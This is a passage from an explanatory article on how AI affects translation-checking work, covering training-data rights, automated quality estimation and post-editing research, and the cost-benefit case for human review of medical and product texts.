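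Copyright law offers translators limited help. Japan generally allows developers to analyse copyrighted works without permission, and rights holders cannot opt out. The European Union lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining and requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. American courts decide case by case. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, however, an appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries.

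Even the European opt-out is of little use to translators who have signed their rights away, because the agency or client then decides whether to opt out. Yamada's proposal for standard contracts, with separate consent and payment for AI training, is therefore more practical than a change in the law. Yamada also suggests collective bodies to gather and distribute fees, as in music.

The payments might be small. A translator who corrected 1,000 of the segments in the example above would earn £675, and a 10% supplement for training rights would add £67.50. Payments based on income from the software could be larger, but someone would have to work out how much each correction had contributed.

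Yamada thinks translators have some bargaining power because models get worse when developers train them repeatedly on AI-generated text, which makes good human work more valuable. But developers have found a partial substitute for that work. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes human corrections as scarce and hard to collect in large numbers. Cohere therefore had a stronger model correct a weaker one's drafts and kept the corrections that improved an automatic score. If such data works as well as human corrections, translators will gain little by refusing to supply theirs.

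### Can software do the checking?

Automating a checker's job involves two tasks: finding the translations that need work, and correcting them.

WMT (2026), an annual machine translation conference, set researchers a new challenge on the first task. Their software had to identify passages that people could publish "without further human intervention". To count as error-free, a passage needed a score of at least 85 from human judges and no marked errors. A paper in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) combines the outputs of several language models and uses a looser test, treating a translation as publishable if it has no major or critical errors. Clients who accept that standard would stop paying for many small corrections.

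Agencies may not need the largest models to check translations. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had small, openly available models score a translation, label its errors and write a corrected version in one step. The models' scores agreed well with human judgements of which translation system was better overall. An agency can run such models on its own computers, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to use a person.

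*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that large language models were good at comparing whole translation systems, but that accurate error detection remained difficult. A checker needs error detection to know which sentence is wrong.

Hämmerl and colleagues give an example from COMETKiwi, a widely used model for scoring translations. An English exercise contained a blank for the student to fill in. A German translation that correctly kept the blank scored 78.89, and one that invented the missing word scored 84.20. An agency that published everything above 80 and paid someone to check the rest would have published the wrong version. COMETKiwi also barely distinguished a correct seven-digit number from an incorrect one. Extra training can fix some of these weaknesses, and post-editors' past corrections can serve as the training data.

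Better translations may also be harder to score. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that scoring models were less reliable on output from the best translation system than on output from weaker ones. Post-editors who could see the scores often chose a draft other than the highest-scoring one.

Progress on the second task, correction, has been faster. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found that language models given a simple prompt could match human post-editors, but that giving them the whole document did not consistently improve the results. That matters for texts like the health service document on virtual wards, where the post-editor had to keep a term consistent throughout.

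*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which one model lists the errors in a translation and another fixes only those. The best version raised the average score for German product texts from 86.4 to 89.9 and typically took about 11 seconds per segment. But the score rose by only 0.2 when the first model wasn't shown similar passages from Amazon's archive of earlier translations. The automatic checker therefore depended heavily on past work, much of it presumably by human translators.

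The automatic checker was also an unreliable guide to when to stop correcting. Wang and Wu had seven models check the repaired German translations for remaining errors. One model flagged 32% of the translations, while two others flagged only 5%. When the models made a second round of corrections, five lowered the average score, one left it unchanged and one raised it slightly.

Language models often make unnecessary changes when they edit translations. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), they rewrote 87 to 99% of the segments in human drafts, while human post-editors rewrote 52%. If a client needs someone to check all those rewrites, automatic editing has created work. The results are much worse in some smaller languages. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) tested automatic post-editing in Sinhala, spoken in Sri Lanka, where the two models it compared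 succeeded only 4.0% and 2.5% of the time.

Several of these experiments used small models, and newer models may already be more consistent and over-edit less. The results are therefore weak evidence that checking jobs will last.

### When is a human check worth paying for?

Clients will stop paying for human checks once a check costs more than the errors it would prevent, even if the software still makes some mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a human check of a 1,000-word text costs £45 and catches every serious error. Such an error would cost the client £2,000 on a product page and £100,000 in a medical leaflet.

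| Chance of a serious error | Expected loss on the product page | Expected loss on the medical leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £100 (worth checking) | £5,000 (worth checking) |
| 1% | £20 (not worth checking) | £1,000 (worth checking) |
| 0.02% | £0.40 (not worth checking) | £20 (not worth checking) |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, people stop checking the product page but still check the leaflet. This fits the experience of Anna, the translation company owner in the article on 虎嗅网. She estimates that AI can do 95% of ordinary written translation, with people mostly reviewing it. She has largely given up low-end written work, but her medical work remains steady.

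Real checkers miss errors, so a check is worth less than the table suggests. But a person may catch errors that a second AI model would miss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so one can approve another's error. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schmidt and colleagues that found a related pattern in scoring, where human judges' errors were independent of each other while those of automatic measures tended to coincide. This is the best technical reason to keep a person involved, but it would weaken if developers built AI checkers that made different mistakes from one another.

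Checking work may also last because someone has to take responsibility for the translation. Courts still need a person to certify translations, but if drafts become reliable, a translator might spend only minutes on each one. Legal work's share of European freelancers' business also fell in 2024. ISO 18587, the post-editing standard, requires a human post-editor, but agencies can choose whether to follow it.

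Being responsible for errors doesn't guarantee good pay either. Rajpal asks who should be accountable when a freelancer repairs AI output and the client delivers it as its own. A contract could make the freelancer liable for an expensive mistake even though the client paid for only a quick check.

### Could more content mean more checking?

Cheap AI output could increase the total amount of checking even if each text needs less. If software clears 60% of translations without human help, clients would have to translate 2.5 times as much for people to check the same number as before. In China, where software completes 30% alone, they would have to translate about 1.43 times as much.

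Clients now translate material they would once have left untranslated. AI cleanup listings have grown quickly but are still only about 2% of new listings on Freelancer.com. The Chinese translation industry's output has fallen, which suggests that extra volume isn't making up for lower prices and automation. However, output is measured in money, so the number of translated words may still have risen.

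Agencies could help settle the question by publishing how many hours they pay people to check translations, with separate totals for routine, legal and medical work. If hours fell in all three while the volume of translation grew, Rajpal's prediction would look right. If hours held steady in legal and medical work and hourly pay rose as older translators retired, checking would still offer a career, though probably to fewer people.
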